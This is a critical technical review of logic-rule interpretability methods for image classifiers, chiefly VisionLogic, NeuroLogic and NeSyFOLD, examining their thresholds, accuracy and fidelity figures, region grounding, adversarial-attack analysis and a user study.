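The choice among the classes that pass this test doesn't use AND or OR. The number of true predicates is the same for every class, so the class with the lowest average rank also has the lowest sum of ranks. Choosing that class is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest weighted sum, where each true predicate has a weight of minus its rank. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this equivalence in the later appendix. The method in effect replaces the network's last layer with another linear layer that has true-or-false inputs and whole-number weights.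 Each step is easier to follow by hand, but the result is closer to a points system than to a logical rule.

### Results on ImageNet

The researchers derived the predicates and lists from ImageNet's training images and tested the ranking score on its 50,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class ranks first, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class ranks in the top five. The network's own accuracy is in brackets.

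| Network | Valid predicates | True predicates per image | Predicates per class | Coverage | Agreement with network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,944 of 2,048 | 9.5 | 567 | 83.5% | 62.2% | 57.8% (80.9%) | 78.1% (95.4%) |
| ConvNeXt | 1,303 of 2,048 | 33.8 | 825 | 83.8% | 72.1% | 67.3% (83.8%) | 81.5% (96.9%) |
| ViT | 1,465 of 1,536 | 42.6 | 1,077 | 80.5% | 70.5% | 65.0% (81.1%) | 78.4% (95.3%) |
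| Swin | 1,460 of 1,536 | 53.6 | 1,227 | 88.6% | 69.7% | 64.6% (81.5%) | 80.9% (95.8%) |

Agreement is fidelity over all images. It is 62–72%, so the score's prediction differs from the network's on roughly three images in ten, and on nearly four in ten for ResNet-50. With 1,000 classes, this level of agreement is far better than chance, and it shows that the pattern of true predicates carries much of the information in the activations. But it is too low for the score's prediction to stand in for the network's. Top-1 accuracy drops by 23 points for ResNet-50 and by 16 or 17 for the others.

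Geng and colleagues write in their introduction that experiments on ResNet and ViT gave a top-5 accuracy above 80%. In the table, these are the only two networks with a figure below 80%, at 78.1% and 78.4%.

The class lists are very long. An average Swin class lists 1,227 of the 1,460 valid predicates, or 84%, so any two classes must share most of their predicates and be distinguished almost entirely by the order of their lists. ResNet-50 has the shortest lists, but an average class still includes 567 predicates, or 29% of the total, which is too many to read as an explanation of what makes a bird a jay. The OR-of-ANDs rule would be even longer than these counts suggest because it would repeat many of the predicates across clauses.

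#### The network's mistakes

Agreement is between 4.4 and 5.5 points higher than top-1 accuracy in every row. This gap shows that the score and the network share some wrong answers, not, as Geng and colleagues conclude, that the method "correctly identifies" about 5% of the images that the network misclassifies. Agreement includes both right and wrong answers, so it can exceed accuracy only if some of the shared answers are wrong. For ResNet-50, both must give the same wrong class on at least 4.4% of all images. The network is wrong on 19.1% of images, so the score reproduces at least 23% of its mistakes. The minimum for the other three networks is 28–30%.

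In shared mistakes, the predicates that are true offer a clue to why the network went wrong. The actual proportion could be higher than these minimums, but the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

#### The "corrected" accuracy

Coverage in this table is, unusually, the share of images that the true class can explain, so calculating it requires the correct label. An image that only wrong classes can explain counts as not covered. The score can never be right on such an image, so accuracy cannot exceed coverage.

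Geng and colleagues therefore divide accuracy by coverage. For ConvNeXt, 67.30% divided by 83.77% gives a top-1 accuracy of about 80.3%, and the same correction gives a top-5 accuracy of 97.2%. They write that this outperforms the network. The top-1 figure does not, since ConvNeXt itself reaches 83.8%. Only the top-5 figure is higher, by 0.4 points. Applying the same division to all four networks gives a mixed picture:

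| Network | Top-1, covered images | Network's top-1, all images | Top-5, covered images | Network's top-5, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 80.9% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 80.3% | 83.8% | 97.2% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 80.7% | 81.1% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Swin | 72.8% | 81.5% | 91.3% | 95.8% |

Even the two favourable top-5 results compare different sets of images. The network's figure includes the uncovered images, on which the score is bound to fail. These are probably harder than average, because an image with predicates never seen in its class is unusual for that class. A fair comparison would test the network on the covered images alone. ConvNeXt's top-5 error rate over all images is 3.1%. If its error rate on the uncovered images is above 5%, it is more accurate than the score on the covered ones. For ViT, whose overall error rate is 4.7%, the threshold is about 13%.

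The correction also gives the score an advantage that the network doesn't have. Keeping only the covered images guarantees that the correct class is still a candidate, while the list condition may already have removed many of the other classes. Selecting those images requires the correct labels, so the uncorrected 67.3% is the relevant figure for using the score on new photographs.

#### Longer rules in transformers

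ResNet-50 has about 10 true predicates per image, compared with 34 for ConvNeXt and 43 and 54 for the two transformers. Geng and colleagues connect this with *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022), which found that transformers and ConvNeXt were more "compositional" and older convolutional networks more "disjunctive". Compositional networks consider many parts of an image jointly. Disjunctive networks can reach a confident answer from any of several small sets of parts.

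A compositional network should have long conjunctions, and a disjunctive one should have many short alternatives. The lengths in the table fit the first prediction but don't test the second, because they are counts of the predicates in each class, not the clauses.

A simpler explanation for the lengths may be that ResNet-50 has one predicate per feature and many activations at or near zero, whereas the other three networks have two predicates per feature and activations that layer normalisation spreads to both sides of zero. More predicates could then be true on an image in those three networks, even if they used no more parts of the image. Jiang and colleagues found that the type of normalisation was especially important, and that batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, made networks less compositional. This makes the two explanations hard to separate by comparing these four networks.

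### Linking predicates to image regions

So far the predicates are only numbers. The first version of VisionLogic links them to image content by covering parts of the photograph with random noise and checking whether the predicate changes from true to false. The 2025 paper gives the outline, and Geng and colleagues list the settings in the later appendix:

1. Start with a large box. For a transformer, it covers the central 90% of the image. For a convolutional network, it surrounds the largest area where the feature responds strongly.
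2. Fill the box with noise and check that the predicate becomes false.
3. Try smaller boxes inside it, each about nine-tenths of the size, and keep one if noise there still makes the predicate false. Stop after ten failed tries.
4. Repeat the search five times and keep the smallest box.
5. Paste the contents of that box onto an image of pure noise and check that the predicate is true.
6. Ask people to outline the relevant part of the box, compare the outlines across many images, and name what they have in common.

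Step 2 tests whether the predicate depends on the region, and step 5 tests whether the region alone is enough for it. These tests give stronger evidence than observing that a feature tends to be active when beaks are present. But noise is unlike anything in the training photographs and can itself disturb the network's output. The researchers later acknowledged this problem and switched to blurring.

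The tests also don't check whether the name is right. A box around a beak also contains a colour, an outline and a texture, and a person decides in step 6 that "beak" is the right word. *FocaLogic* (Zhao, Chen and Xu, 2026) criticises VisionLogic for this reliance on human annotation, for needing access to the network's internal features, and for lacking a comprehensive evaluation of the network's behaviour.

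Their alternative cuts a photograph into regions and removes them one by one to find small sets that preserve the prediction. If the sets {1, 2, 3, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {1, 4} are each enough, the rule is "1 AND (4 OR (2 AND 3 AND (5 OR 6)))". Finding this rule requires only the network's predictions. However, region 4 exists only in that photograph, so the rule can't be extended to a class as a rule about features can.

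In the noise tests on ResNet-50, predicate p170 stayed true when the researchers moved a fox's ears elsewhere in the image, but p1916 became false when they moved a squirrel's tail. The name "squirrel's tail" therefore leaves out part of what p1916 requires.

Other predicates tracked whole objects. For p908 and p219, found in the classes church and squirrel, hiding any single part had no effect, but hiding the whole object made the predicate false. Such predicates tend to rank first in their class. This limits how much a rule's top-ranked predicate can explain, because "church-like object, so church" nearly restates the prediction.

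Geng and colleagues also compared their boxes with those from three saliency-map methods, Grad-CAM and two related ones. On 2,000 images, they counted a result as correct if the network's prediction was right and the box overlapped sufficiently with a box that people had drawn around the object. VisionLogic scored 53.6%, against 49.9% for the best of the other methods. It used the box of the highest-ranked predicate, which often tracks the whole object, so this test suits it well. The test measures how well a method finds objects, so if a network recognised wolves by the snow around them, a method that correctly marked the snow would get a low score.

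### Adversarial attacks as predicates switched off or on

An adversarial attack changes an image so that the network misclassifies it. According to Geng and colleagues, an attack may switch off the leading predicates of the true class or switch on predicates of other classes. They attribute the mistake to whichever change is enough by itself to alter the prediction.

They applied three attacks to the jay from the earlier example:

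- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's gradients to find small, damaging pixel changes, turned the rule into "p1220 AND p489 AND p537 AND p844, so tray". The researchers attribute the mistake to the newly active p1220.
- Gaussian noise left the three original predicates true but added many others, and the answer became "badger".
- Pixelation, which merges the image into coarse blocks, switched off all three original predicates, and the answer became "black grouse".

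A problem with the local rules is that they list every true predicate, whether or not the feature behind it adds to the predicted class's score. The rule for "tray", for example, includes p844 and the beak predicate, p489, both of which were also in the rule for "jay". Read literally, this means that a beak is part of the reason for predicting "tray". The revised version of VisionLogic separates active features from those it selects to explain a prediction.

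For a wider test, Geng and colleagues took 1,000 validation images and successfully attacked each one with each method. The table gives the share of mistakes that they attribute to predicates switching off. They attribute the rest to predicates switching on.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 21.4% | 37.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 11.6% | 32.9% | 56.1% |
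| ViT | 14.9% | 26.7% | 65.3% |
| Swin | 10.9% | 29.8% | 61.2% |

Noise mainly switches predicates on in all four networks. Pixelation does too, but less often, plausibly because it destroys fine detail that some predicates depend on. PGD is the only attack whose main effect differs between networks. It mostly switches predicates on in ResNet-50 and off in the other three. Geng and colleagues relate this to rule length, since ResNet-50 has few true predicates to switch off, while the transformers have many.

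The researchers assign every mistake to exactly one of the two causes. This is surprising because, under the definitions, either change alone could be enough for some images, and for others the mistake might require both. They note that the two often occur together but don't explain how they chose a single cause in those cases.

The analysis also depends on the ranking score choosing the same class as the network. The accuracy figures imply that the score and ResNet-50 choose different classes on at least 28% of the images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. For the other networks, the figure is about 20% or more. On those images, the predicates don't explain the network's original choice, so a change in them is weak evidence of why an attack succeeded.

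## VisionLogic, revised version (2026): the features that reproduce a prediction

The first version of VisionLogic, which Geng and colleagues submitted on 13 March 2025, inferred an image's class from its true predicates and agreed with the network on 62–72% of images. The revised paper is undated but probably from late September 2026. Its title replaces "interpretable logic rules" with "decision-relevant visual concepts", which matches the change in method. The revised method takes the network's prediction as given and finds a small set of features that is enough to reproduce it. It still uses predicates, but to describe those features rather than to form a rule that classifies images.

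### Adding features until the prediction returns

Take an image that the network assigns to class c. The method sorts the features by their contributions to the score of c, largest first. Every class starts at its bias, and the method then adds the features one at a time, in this order, to the scores of all the classes. With the features renumbered to match the order, the score of any class k after m of them is

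b_k + W_k1·z_1 + … + W_km·z_m

The method stops at the first m, from 1 upwards, at which c has the highest score, and it keeps those m features. It always stops eventually, because adding all the features gives the network's own scores. The margin of c over a rival class k after m features is

(b_c − b_k) + (W_c1 − W_k1)·z_1 + … + (W_cm − W_km)·z_m

and, ties aside, it must be positive for every rival before the method can stop.

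Suppose a network has to choose between fox and wolf, with biases of 0 and 0.5, and that three features each have an activation of 1:

| Feature added | Adds to fox | Adds to wolf | Fox total | Wolf total | Fox's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| pointed ears | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| red fur | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| snow | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

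The method selects pointed ears first because they add the most to fox's score, but they add just as much to wolf's. Adding red fur gives fox the highest score, so the method stops and keeps both features.

This improves on the first version, which ranked features within one class without considering rival classes. It needs no retraining, gradients or concept labels, and it takes little computation, at most about two million additions per image for ResNet-50.

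Each selected feature also gets a sign based on its activation rather than its contribution. The sign is plus if the activation is zero or more and minus if it is negative. Geng and colleagues no longer tie the sign to GELU.

### How much the selected set explains

In the fox example, red fur alone would have reproduced the prediction, with fox scoring 1.2 and wolf 0. The method also keeps the ears, which come first because it ranks features by how much they add to the fox score. It compares fox with the other classes only when deciding whether to stop. It therefore selects the shortest run from the top of the list that reproduces the prediction, which can include more features than necessary.

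VisionLogic does not guarantee that its set of features is subset-minimal (nothing can be removed from it) or cardinality-minimal (it has the smallest possible size), as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines these terms. *DD-CAM* (2026) comes closer to the first standard by searching for a set of late-layer units from which no single unit can be removed without changing the top prediction. The units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer in a convolutional network, and image patches in a vision transformer. In the fox example, this criterion would remove the ears from the set.

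Even testing the removal of each feature in turn can miss a smaller sufficient set. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, assumes that adding parts to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If that holds, this test is enough to establish that a set is minimal. The assumption can fail for a weighted sum. Adding snow cuts fox's margin from 1.2 to 0.5, and a stronger snow feature would have put wolf ahead until a later feature restored fox's lead.

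An image may also have several equally good sets. In the bird network (weights 2, 2 and 1, cut-off 2.5), any two features are enough when all three are at 1, but the method keeps only f1 and f2. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same problem in explanations that pick out parts of a network, and proposes recovering all the minimal sets. VisionLogic returns only one set per image, so a feature it leaves out may still be able to support the prediction.

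The selected set is also weaker than an abductive explanation, because it only has to reproduce the prediction when the other features are zero. If the activation of snow rises from 1 to 2, wolf overtakes fox by 4.0 to 3.8.

Zero also means different things in different networks. In ResNet-50, it is the lowest value a feature can have, so setting a feature to zero removes it. In the other three networks, layer normalisation centres the features near zero, so zero is closer to an ordinary value. This difference affects any comparison of how many features each network "needs".

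### A threshold for each class

The revised version gives each signed feature a separate threshold for every class in which the method selects it, whereas the first version used a single threshold for all classes. For a positive feature, the threshold is the lowest activation among the images of that predicted class on which the method selected the feature. For a negative feature, it is the highest. As before, the predicate holds when the activation is at least the threshold for a positive feature, or at most the threshold for a negative one.

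The four bird images from the previous section show the effect:

| Activations (f1, f2, f3) | Sum after each added feature | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 2.8 | f1 |
| (0.9, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.8, 2.8 | f1, f2 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.6, 2.3, 2.9 | f1, f3, f2 |
| (0.6, 1.2, 0) | 2.4, 3.6 | f2, f1 |

The thresholds are 0.6 for f1, 0.3 for f2 and 0.7 for f3. This improves on the first version, which gave f3 no working predicate even though the third image needs it.

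The third image is unusual because all its features are fairly weak, so the method has to select every one, including f2 at only 0.3. Without that image, the threshold for f2 would be 0.5.

As in the first version, a threshold can also come from an image on which other features contributed most to the prediction. The threshold of 0.6 for f1 comes from the fourth image, where f2 contributed twice as much as f1. The revised paper builds no class rules from its thresholds, which would be a poor basis for such rules.

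Geng and colleagues had argued against separate thresholds for each class in an intermediate version of the paper, which learned its thresholds by gradient descent. They wrote that such thresholds harm transfer and readability, and that one shared threshold gives stable predicates. In the revised version, they justify the change on the grounds that a feature may stand for different things in different classes. Both arguments have some force, and readers must now remember that the same label, such as p(606,+), can mean a different cut-off in each class.

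### Active features and selected features

A predicate can be true on an image even if the method did not select its feature. For example, a new bird might have activations (1.4, 0.4, 0.1). Both f1 and f2 pass their thresholds, so both are active, but the method selects only f1, which brings the sum to 2.8 by itself. The first version listed every true predicate in its local rules, which is how a beak became part of the reason for "tray". The revised version deals with this problem by separating active features from selected ones.

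The gap between the two is often wide. In class 326 of the ViT network, the positive predicate for feature 257 is active on 78.1% of images, while the method selects the feature on 10.0%. In class 713 of ConvNeXt, the negative predicate for feature 90 is active on 93.0% and selected on 9.3%. The median counts per image are smaller but show the same pattern:

| Network | Active predicates (median) | Selected predicates (median) |
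|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT | 7 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 9 | 4 |
| Swin | 15 | 7 |

Part of the gap follows from the definitions. On the images that set the thresholds, every selected feature is automatically active, so the active share is never lower than the selected share. The size of the gap depends on the weakest selected case. If one odd image lowers the threshold for feature 257, the active share rises while the selected share stays at 10.0%. Even so, the figures show that a feature can often be fairly strong without entering the selected set. The network may still use it on the other images, since its contribution remains in the full sum.

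ResNet-50's median of one means that a single feature reproduces the prediction on at least half of the images. This is less informative than it sounds because, if the biases are ignored, a lone feature with any positive activation favours the class with the largest weight for it. Its threshold is then just the lowest activation that occurred, and the network's prediction does not change at that value.

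The new counts also make the contrast between network types less clear. In the first version, both transformers had more true predicates per image than ConvNeXt. In the revised version, ConvNeXt has a higher median than ViT for both active and selected predicates.

Some features recur across a large part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method selects the positive form of ConvNeXt's feature 817 on at least 1% of images in 534 classes, and on at least 5% in 465. For Swin's feature 606, the figures are 327 and 241 classes. A feature this common may be like the pointed ears in the fox example, adding a lot to the scores of many classes but separating few of them. Its weights for those classes would show whether it is.

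### Thresholds on new images

Geng and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed and ran the selection procedure on images not used to set them. The median counts stayed the same. Of the features selected on the new images, 98.6–99.5% already had a predicate for that class and sign, and 97.4–98.9% of those passed the threshold.

High pass rates are expected here, whether or not the threshold marks anything meaningful. If old and new images come from the same distribution, the chance that a new value falls below the lowest of n earlier ones is about 1 in n + 1. A threshold set at the minimum of 37 earlier values would therefore give a pass rate of 97.4%, and one set at the minimum of 90 would give 98.9%.

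A conjunction also fails more often than its individual predicates. If seven predicates are selected, which is the median for Swin, and they fail independently, all seven would pass on only 83–93% of images. More importantly, the test applies each predicate to images that the network has already assigned to its class. It therefore doesn't measure how often the predicate would be true of other classes, which matters for a rule that classifies images. The paper acknowledges that its selections explain existing predictions and do not assign classes independently. The selected sets reproduce every prediction by construction, so this result is not comparable to the first version's agreement figures.

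### Finding the image region by blurring

Grounding now covers only predicates that are both active and selected. For each one, the procedure is:

1. Use Grad-CAM to map where the image drives this particular feature, and draw boxes around the areas with the strongest response.
2. Blur all the boxes together and recompute the predicate.
3. If the predicate is still true, include areas with a weaker response and try again.
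4. If the search fails, repeat it with another mapping method, such as Score-CAM.
5. Accept the first region whose blurring makes the predicate false. If there is none, leave the predicate without a location on that image.

The maps only identify candidate regions, which the blurring test then confirms or rejects. Blurring disturbs the image less than the first version's random noise, but the revised procedure drops the second test, which checked whether the region alone could activate the predicate. The results are therefore evidence that the predicate depends on the region, but not that the region is enough to activate it.

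The threshold also affects the result, so one unusual photograph can change what the method highlights in others. Suppose f2 has an activation of 1.2 on an image of a bird. With a threshold of 0.5, blurring has to lower the activation by more than 0.7. If the unusual photograph has brought the threshold down to 0.3, blurring has to lower it by more than 0.9, which may require blurring a larger region.

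For display, the researchers colour only the parts of the boxes that a segmentation program, BiRefNet, classifies as foreground. They ran the blurring test on the whole boxes rather than just the coloured parts, because an object's outline or surroundings may matter too. The difference is most important when a network relies on the background. If a predicate for wolves depends on snow, for example, the colouring may cover the wolf and leave out the snow.

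### Features with several meanings

Once a predicate has regions on many images, people look for what the regions share, and they often find more than one thing. The first version's feature 1878 responded to both fox ears and church tops, and predicate p1916 in ResNet-50 became false when the researchers hid either a squirrel's tail or its paws.

Feature 1878 behaves like a disjunction, "ears OR church top", while p1916 behaves like a conjunction, "tail AND paws", on the images in question. A rule that treats each predicate as a single concept hides this structure. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which searches for minimal sufficient sets of features in vision networks, notes more generally that features inside a network rarely correspond to properties such as "pointy ears".

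Separate thresholds for each class help only partly. The threshold for feature 1878 can differ between foxes and churches, but it does not show which of the two the feature has detected. The reader knows that from the class the network has already predicted.

Conversely, several features sometimes respond to the same concept. Hiding one region can then switch off several predicates at once, which the researchers saw more in transformers than in convolutional networks. Three predicates joined by AND may therefore rest on one piece of visual evidence.

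### The study with 465 participants

The researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions help people predict a network's answer. Participants studied 5, 10 and then 15 images with the network's predictions. After each round they saw seven images without explanations and guessed the network's answer. Each person was in one of five groups. Three groups saw explanations from VisionLogic, ACE or CRAFT, and the other two were a baseline and a control. ACE finds concepts by clustering similar image segments, and CRAFT breaks concepts down repeatedly and measures how sensitive the prediction is to each.

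The utility score is a group's average accuracy divided by the baseline group's, so a score above 1 means that people did better than the baseline. The p-values below allow for the number of comparisons:

| | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 161 | 114 | 190 |
| Baseline group's average accuracy | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Utility of control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
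| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| VisionLogic against baseline | better (p = 0.03) | no significant difference (p = 0.16) | no gain |
| VisionLogic against ACE | better (p = 0.02) | better (p = 0.005) | higher score |
| VisionLogic against CRAFT | better (p < 0.001) | better (p = 0.03) | higher score |

VisionLogic beat both rival methods in all three scenarios, and the paper reports that its lead over both was statistically significant in the first two. But ACE did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse, so beating it is a modest achievement. Only the husky and wolf scenario gives good evidence that VisionLogic's explanations helped more than the baseline.

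The other two scenarios left less room for improvement. With a baseline accuracy of 89.0%, even perfect answers on otters and beavers would give a utility of only 1.12. The scores of the 18 people who saw VisionLogic's explanations in that scenario had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 11–17 in the other groups, probably because most scores were close to the maximum. A small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

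The intermediate version of the paper reports the same participants, so the pictures they saw presumably came from its earlier selection procedure. To keep the comparison with ACE and CRAFT fair, the researchers also removed all information about the structure of the rules. The study is therefore evidence that the highlighted regions aid understanding, at least for huskies and wolves, but it did not test whether ANDs, ORs and thresholds help human readers.

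## NeuroLogic and NeSyFOLD: thresholds set from activations

NeuroLogic and NeSyFOLD set each threshold from the activations of many images. Both versions of VisionLogic instead use the most extreme image that qualifies, so one unusual image can change the threshold. NeuroLogic and NeSyFOLD then apply their thresholds to the training images to produce a table of true-or-false values, and look for rules in that table.

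### Purity: a threshold that separates one class from the rest

NeuroLogic exists in two versions. In the first, from January 2025, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, judge a threshold t for class c by its purity:

purity(t) = (share of class-c inputs with activation at least t) + (share of all other inputs with activation below t)

A purity of 2 means the threshold separates the class perfectly. If a feature is never negative, a threshold of 0 has a purity of 1, because every input passes it. The method tries evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and the feature's mean activation on the class and keeps the one with the highest purity.

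Take feature f1 of the bird network. On the four birds from the earlier examples, its activations are 1.4, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose that on five other images they are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7:

| Threshold | Birds at or above it | Other images below it | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.75 |

The best of these is 0.6. The first version of VisionLogic, which used only the birds for which f1 was the largest contributor, gave 0.8. Purity is also much less sensitive to odd images, since one photograph in a class of 1,300 changes the first share by less than 0.001.

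Purity weights the two shares equally, regardless of how many inputs each is computed from. Suppose 90% of jays pass a threshold and 90% of all other images fail it, for a purity of 1.8. With 1,000 equally common classes, fewer than 1% of the images that pass are jays. When there are many classes, a predicate can therefore have high purity and still be weak evidence for its class, so the rules have to combine several predicates.

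### Choosing the neurons

The first version of NeuroLogic selects neurons by their weights as well as their activations. For a network such as ResNet-50, it averages each neuron's contribution to a class over the images of that class and keeps the k neurons with the highest averages. In a network with several fully connected layers, it first looks for neurons in a chosen layer that are on for at least 95% of one class's inputs and are not shared with any other class. For each of these neurons, it then keeps the k neurons in the preceding layer that contribute most to it.

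The current version ranks neurons by purity and keeps the top k for each class. Because it does not need class weights, it no longer depends on a layer that feeds directly into the classes, but it is also less closely tied to the network's arithmetic. Geng and colleagues describe it as working on any chosen layer, including those of a transformer.

Ranking by purity doesn't remove features that several classes share, either. Suppose a pointed-ears feature passes its threshold on every fox and every wolf but on nothing else. It stays below its threshold on 998 of the 999 classes other than fox, so its purity for fox is almost 2, even though it doesn't distinguish foxes from wolves.

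### From activation patterns to a rule

With k predicates for a class, every training input of that class produces a pattern of k true-or-false values. As in VisionLogic's first version, each distinct pattern becomes a clause and OR joins the clauses, but NeuroLogic also writes the false predicates into the clause as negations. In the paper's example, five inputs produce three distinct patterns over four predicates:

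(p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND p3 AND NOT p4) OR (p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3 AND p4), so the class is c

This rule accepts the three recorded patterns and no others, so it works like a lookup table. The current version compresses such rules with a decision tree, which checks one predicate at a time and skips those that make no difference. Here a tree could check p1, then p2, then p3, and look at p4 only if p3 is false. That leaves two clauses with seven predicates between them, instead of three clauses with twelve:

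(p1 AND p2 AND p3) OR (p1 AND p2 AND NOT p3 AND p4)

The tree also gives an answer for patterns that never occurred in training, which the lookup table cannot do.

Negations matter most for classes that have no features of their own. Geng and colleagues trained a small network to tell three species of iris apart from four measurements of each flower. They found neurons specific to Setosa and Virginica but none for Versicolor. After merging patterns by hand, they obtained these rules:

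- p3 AND p10 AND p11, so Setosa
- p5 AND p6 AND p9, so Virginica
- NOT (p3 OR p4 OR p8 OR p10 OR p11), so Versicolor

The network seems to recognise Versicolor by the absence of signs of the other two species, and the rules express this directly. But merging also made the Virginica and Versicolor rules overlap. On three of the 50 Virginica flowers, p5, p6 and p9 are true and p8 is false. These flowers satisfy the Virginica rule, and they also satisfy the Versicolor rule unless one of the four Setosa predicates is true. The paper reports that the rules and the network made the same number of errors of each kind, but it doesn't explain how a flower is classified when it satisfies both rules.

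### Larger networks

The first version's rules grow quickly on harder tasks. The researchers applied it to a network for handwritten digits with four layers of 256 neurons, and to ResNet-50:

| Network and images | Predicates per class | Clauses per class | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, training set | 18.2 | 1,636.5 | 91.32% | 99.09% |
| Digits, test set | 18.2 | 1,636.5 | 89.38% | 97.64% |
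| ResNet-50 | 15 | 236 | 71.27% | 76.13% |

A full digit rule, in which every clause mentions every predicate, would have roughly 30,000 predicates per class. The researchers had already deleted patterns with fewer than three true predicates as outliers.

For digits, the rules classify an image only if it matches the rule of exactly one class. Otherwise they leave it undecided, so some of the eight-point loss in accuracy comes from undecided images rather than wrong answers. Geng and colleagues regard leaving an image undecided as safer than always choosing a class, as a network does.

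The ResNet-50 result looks better than VisionLogic's, since accuracy drops by about 5 points instead of 23. However, the paper doesn't specify which images were used to measure the 71.27%. If the clauses came from those same images, each image matches its own class's rule by construction, and the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on new photographs.

The researchers also grounded some of the ResNet-50 predicates by covering image regions, as in VisionLogic, and then wrote shorter rules by hand, including

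nose AND ears AND legs, so English springer

All 892 images of English springers satisfied this rule, and 779 of 904 images of garbage trucks satisfied "tires AND truck body AND truck head". These counts measure how much of each class its rule covers, but not how many images of other classes the rule would wrongly accept. ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds, and most have a nose, ears and legs in view. The predicates might respond only to a springer's nose and ears, but then their names leave out what identifies the breed.

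As in VisionLogic, predicates and concepts did not match one to one. Both p1007 and p940 tracked a dog's nose, while p538 tracked church windows and doors in one class and garbage truck windscreens in another.

### Comparison with earlier extractors, and a test on tweets

For the current version, Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with three other extractors on four small benchmarks. C5.0 is a standard rule learner that can copy a network using only its inputs and answers. ECLAIRE, from 2021, learns rules from hidden-layer activations, then rewrites their conditions in terms of the original inputs. CGXPLAIN also uses the hidden layers but chooses its rules by linear programming, which lets it weigh fidelity, or how often the rules match the network's answers, against length. NeuroLogic's fidelity was 90.3–92.7%.

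Geng and colleagues' main argument for NeuroLogic over earlier methods is that it scales better. It builds rules on one layer and grounds its predicates afterwards, which avoids computationally demanding layer-by-layer substitution. The four benchmarks can't show whether fidelity holds at a larger scale, and the researchers reported only accuracy for the digits network and ResNet-50.

Their test on a transformer has the same gap. They extracted rules from DistilBERT, a compact six-layer language model, used here to classify the sentiment of tweets. Rules built on the sixth layer classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the network.

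The near-identical accuracy is good evidence that the true-or-false values keep most of the information needed for the task. It is much weaker evidence about fidelity, which the paper doesn't report for this experiment. With these accuracies, fidelity could be anywhere from 61%, if the two classifiers erred on entirely different tweets, to almost 100%, if they made the same errors.

### NeSyFOLD: a threshold from the mean and the spread

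In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replace everything after a convolutional network's last convolutional layer with a set of rules. They tested this on VGG16, an older image network whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image.

The method first reduces each map to one number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This discards the position of the response, so a predicate can express "there is a bed" but not "the bed is on the left". The threshold for a filter is then

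threshold = α × (mean norm over the training images) + γ × (standard deviation of the norms)

with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.7 in the experiments. If a filter's norms have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, its threshold is 6 + 2.8 = 8.8, and the filter counts as active on any image where its norm exceeds 8.8.

This needs only one pass through the training images and gives each filter one threshold for all classes. But the formula doesn't use the class labels, so the threshold may not be the one that best separates the classes. In the bird example, the nine activations have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.39, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.64. One bird image falls below this threshold and one non-bird image exceeds it, which gives a purity of 1.55, compared with 1.80 for the best threshold.

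### Ordered rules with exceptions

The next step uses FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm by Wang and Gupta that learns rules from tables. It produces default rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions. The standard example is "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin".

FOLD-SE-M starts a rule for a class by adding conditions that cover many images of the class and few of the others. If the rule still covers some images from other classes, the algorithm swaps the roles of the two groups and calls itself to find a rule for those images. That rule becomes an exception to the first and can have exceptions of its own.

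Suppose the training set has 100 bedrooms and 100 bathrooms, and the predicate "bed" is true on 90 bedrooms and, because the filter also responds to folded towels, on 30 bathrooms. The algorithm now looks for something that picks out those 30 bathrooms from the 90 bedrooms. The predicate "sink" is true on 28 of the bathrooms and 2 of the bedrooms, so the result is

bedroom if bed and not ab1
ab1 if sink

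where "ab1" stands for "abnormal case 1". Together the two lines mean "bedroom if bed and not sink", which covers 88 bedrooms and 2 bathrooms.

Two settings control the length of the rules. The first limits the ratio of wrong to right images that a rule may cover before exceptions are added. In later experiments, Padalkar and colleagues set this ratio to 0.8, so a rule that covers 90 bedrooms could also cover up to 72 other images at this stage. The second sets the minimum number of training images a rule must cover to be kept.

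The finished rules form an ordered list. To classify an image, the interpreter reads the list from the top and stops at the first rule that holds. This prevents the double matches that can occur in NeuroLogic, and it keeps the rules short, because later rules needn't repeat what earlier ones have excluded. But the meaning of a later rule then depends on the rules above it. If the second rule is "bathroom if tiles", it means "bathroom if tiles, and not (bed and not sink)". The lower rules in a long list can become much longer when written out in full as an OR of ANDs.

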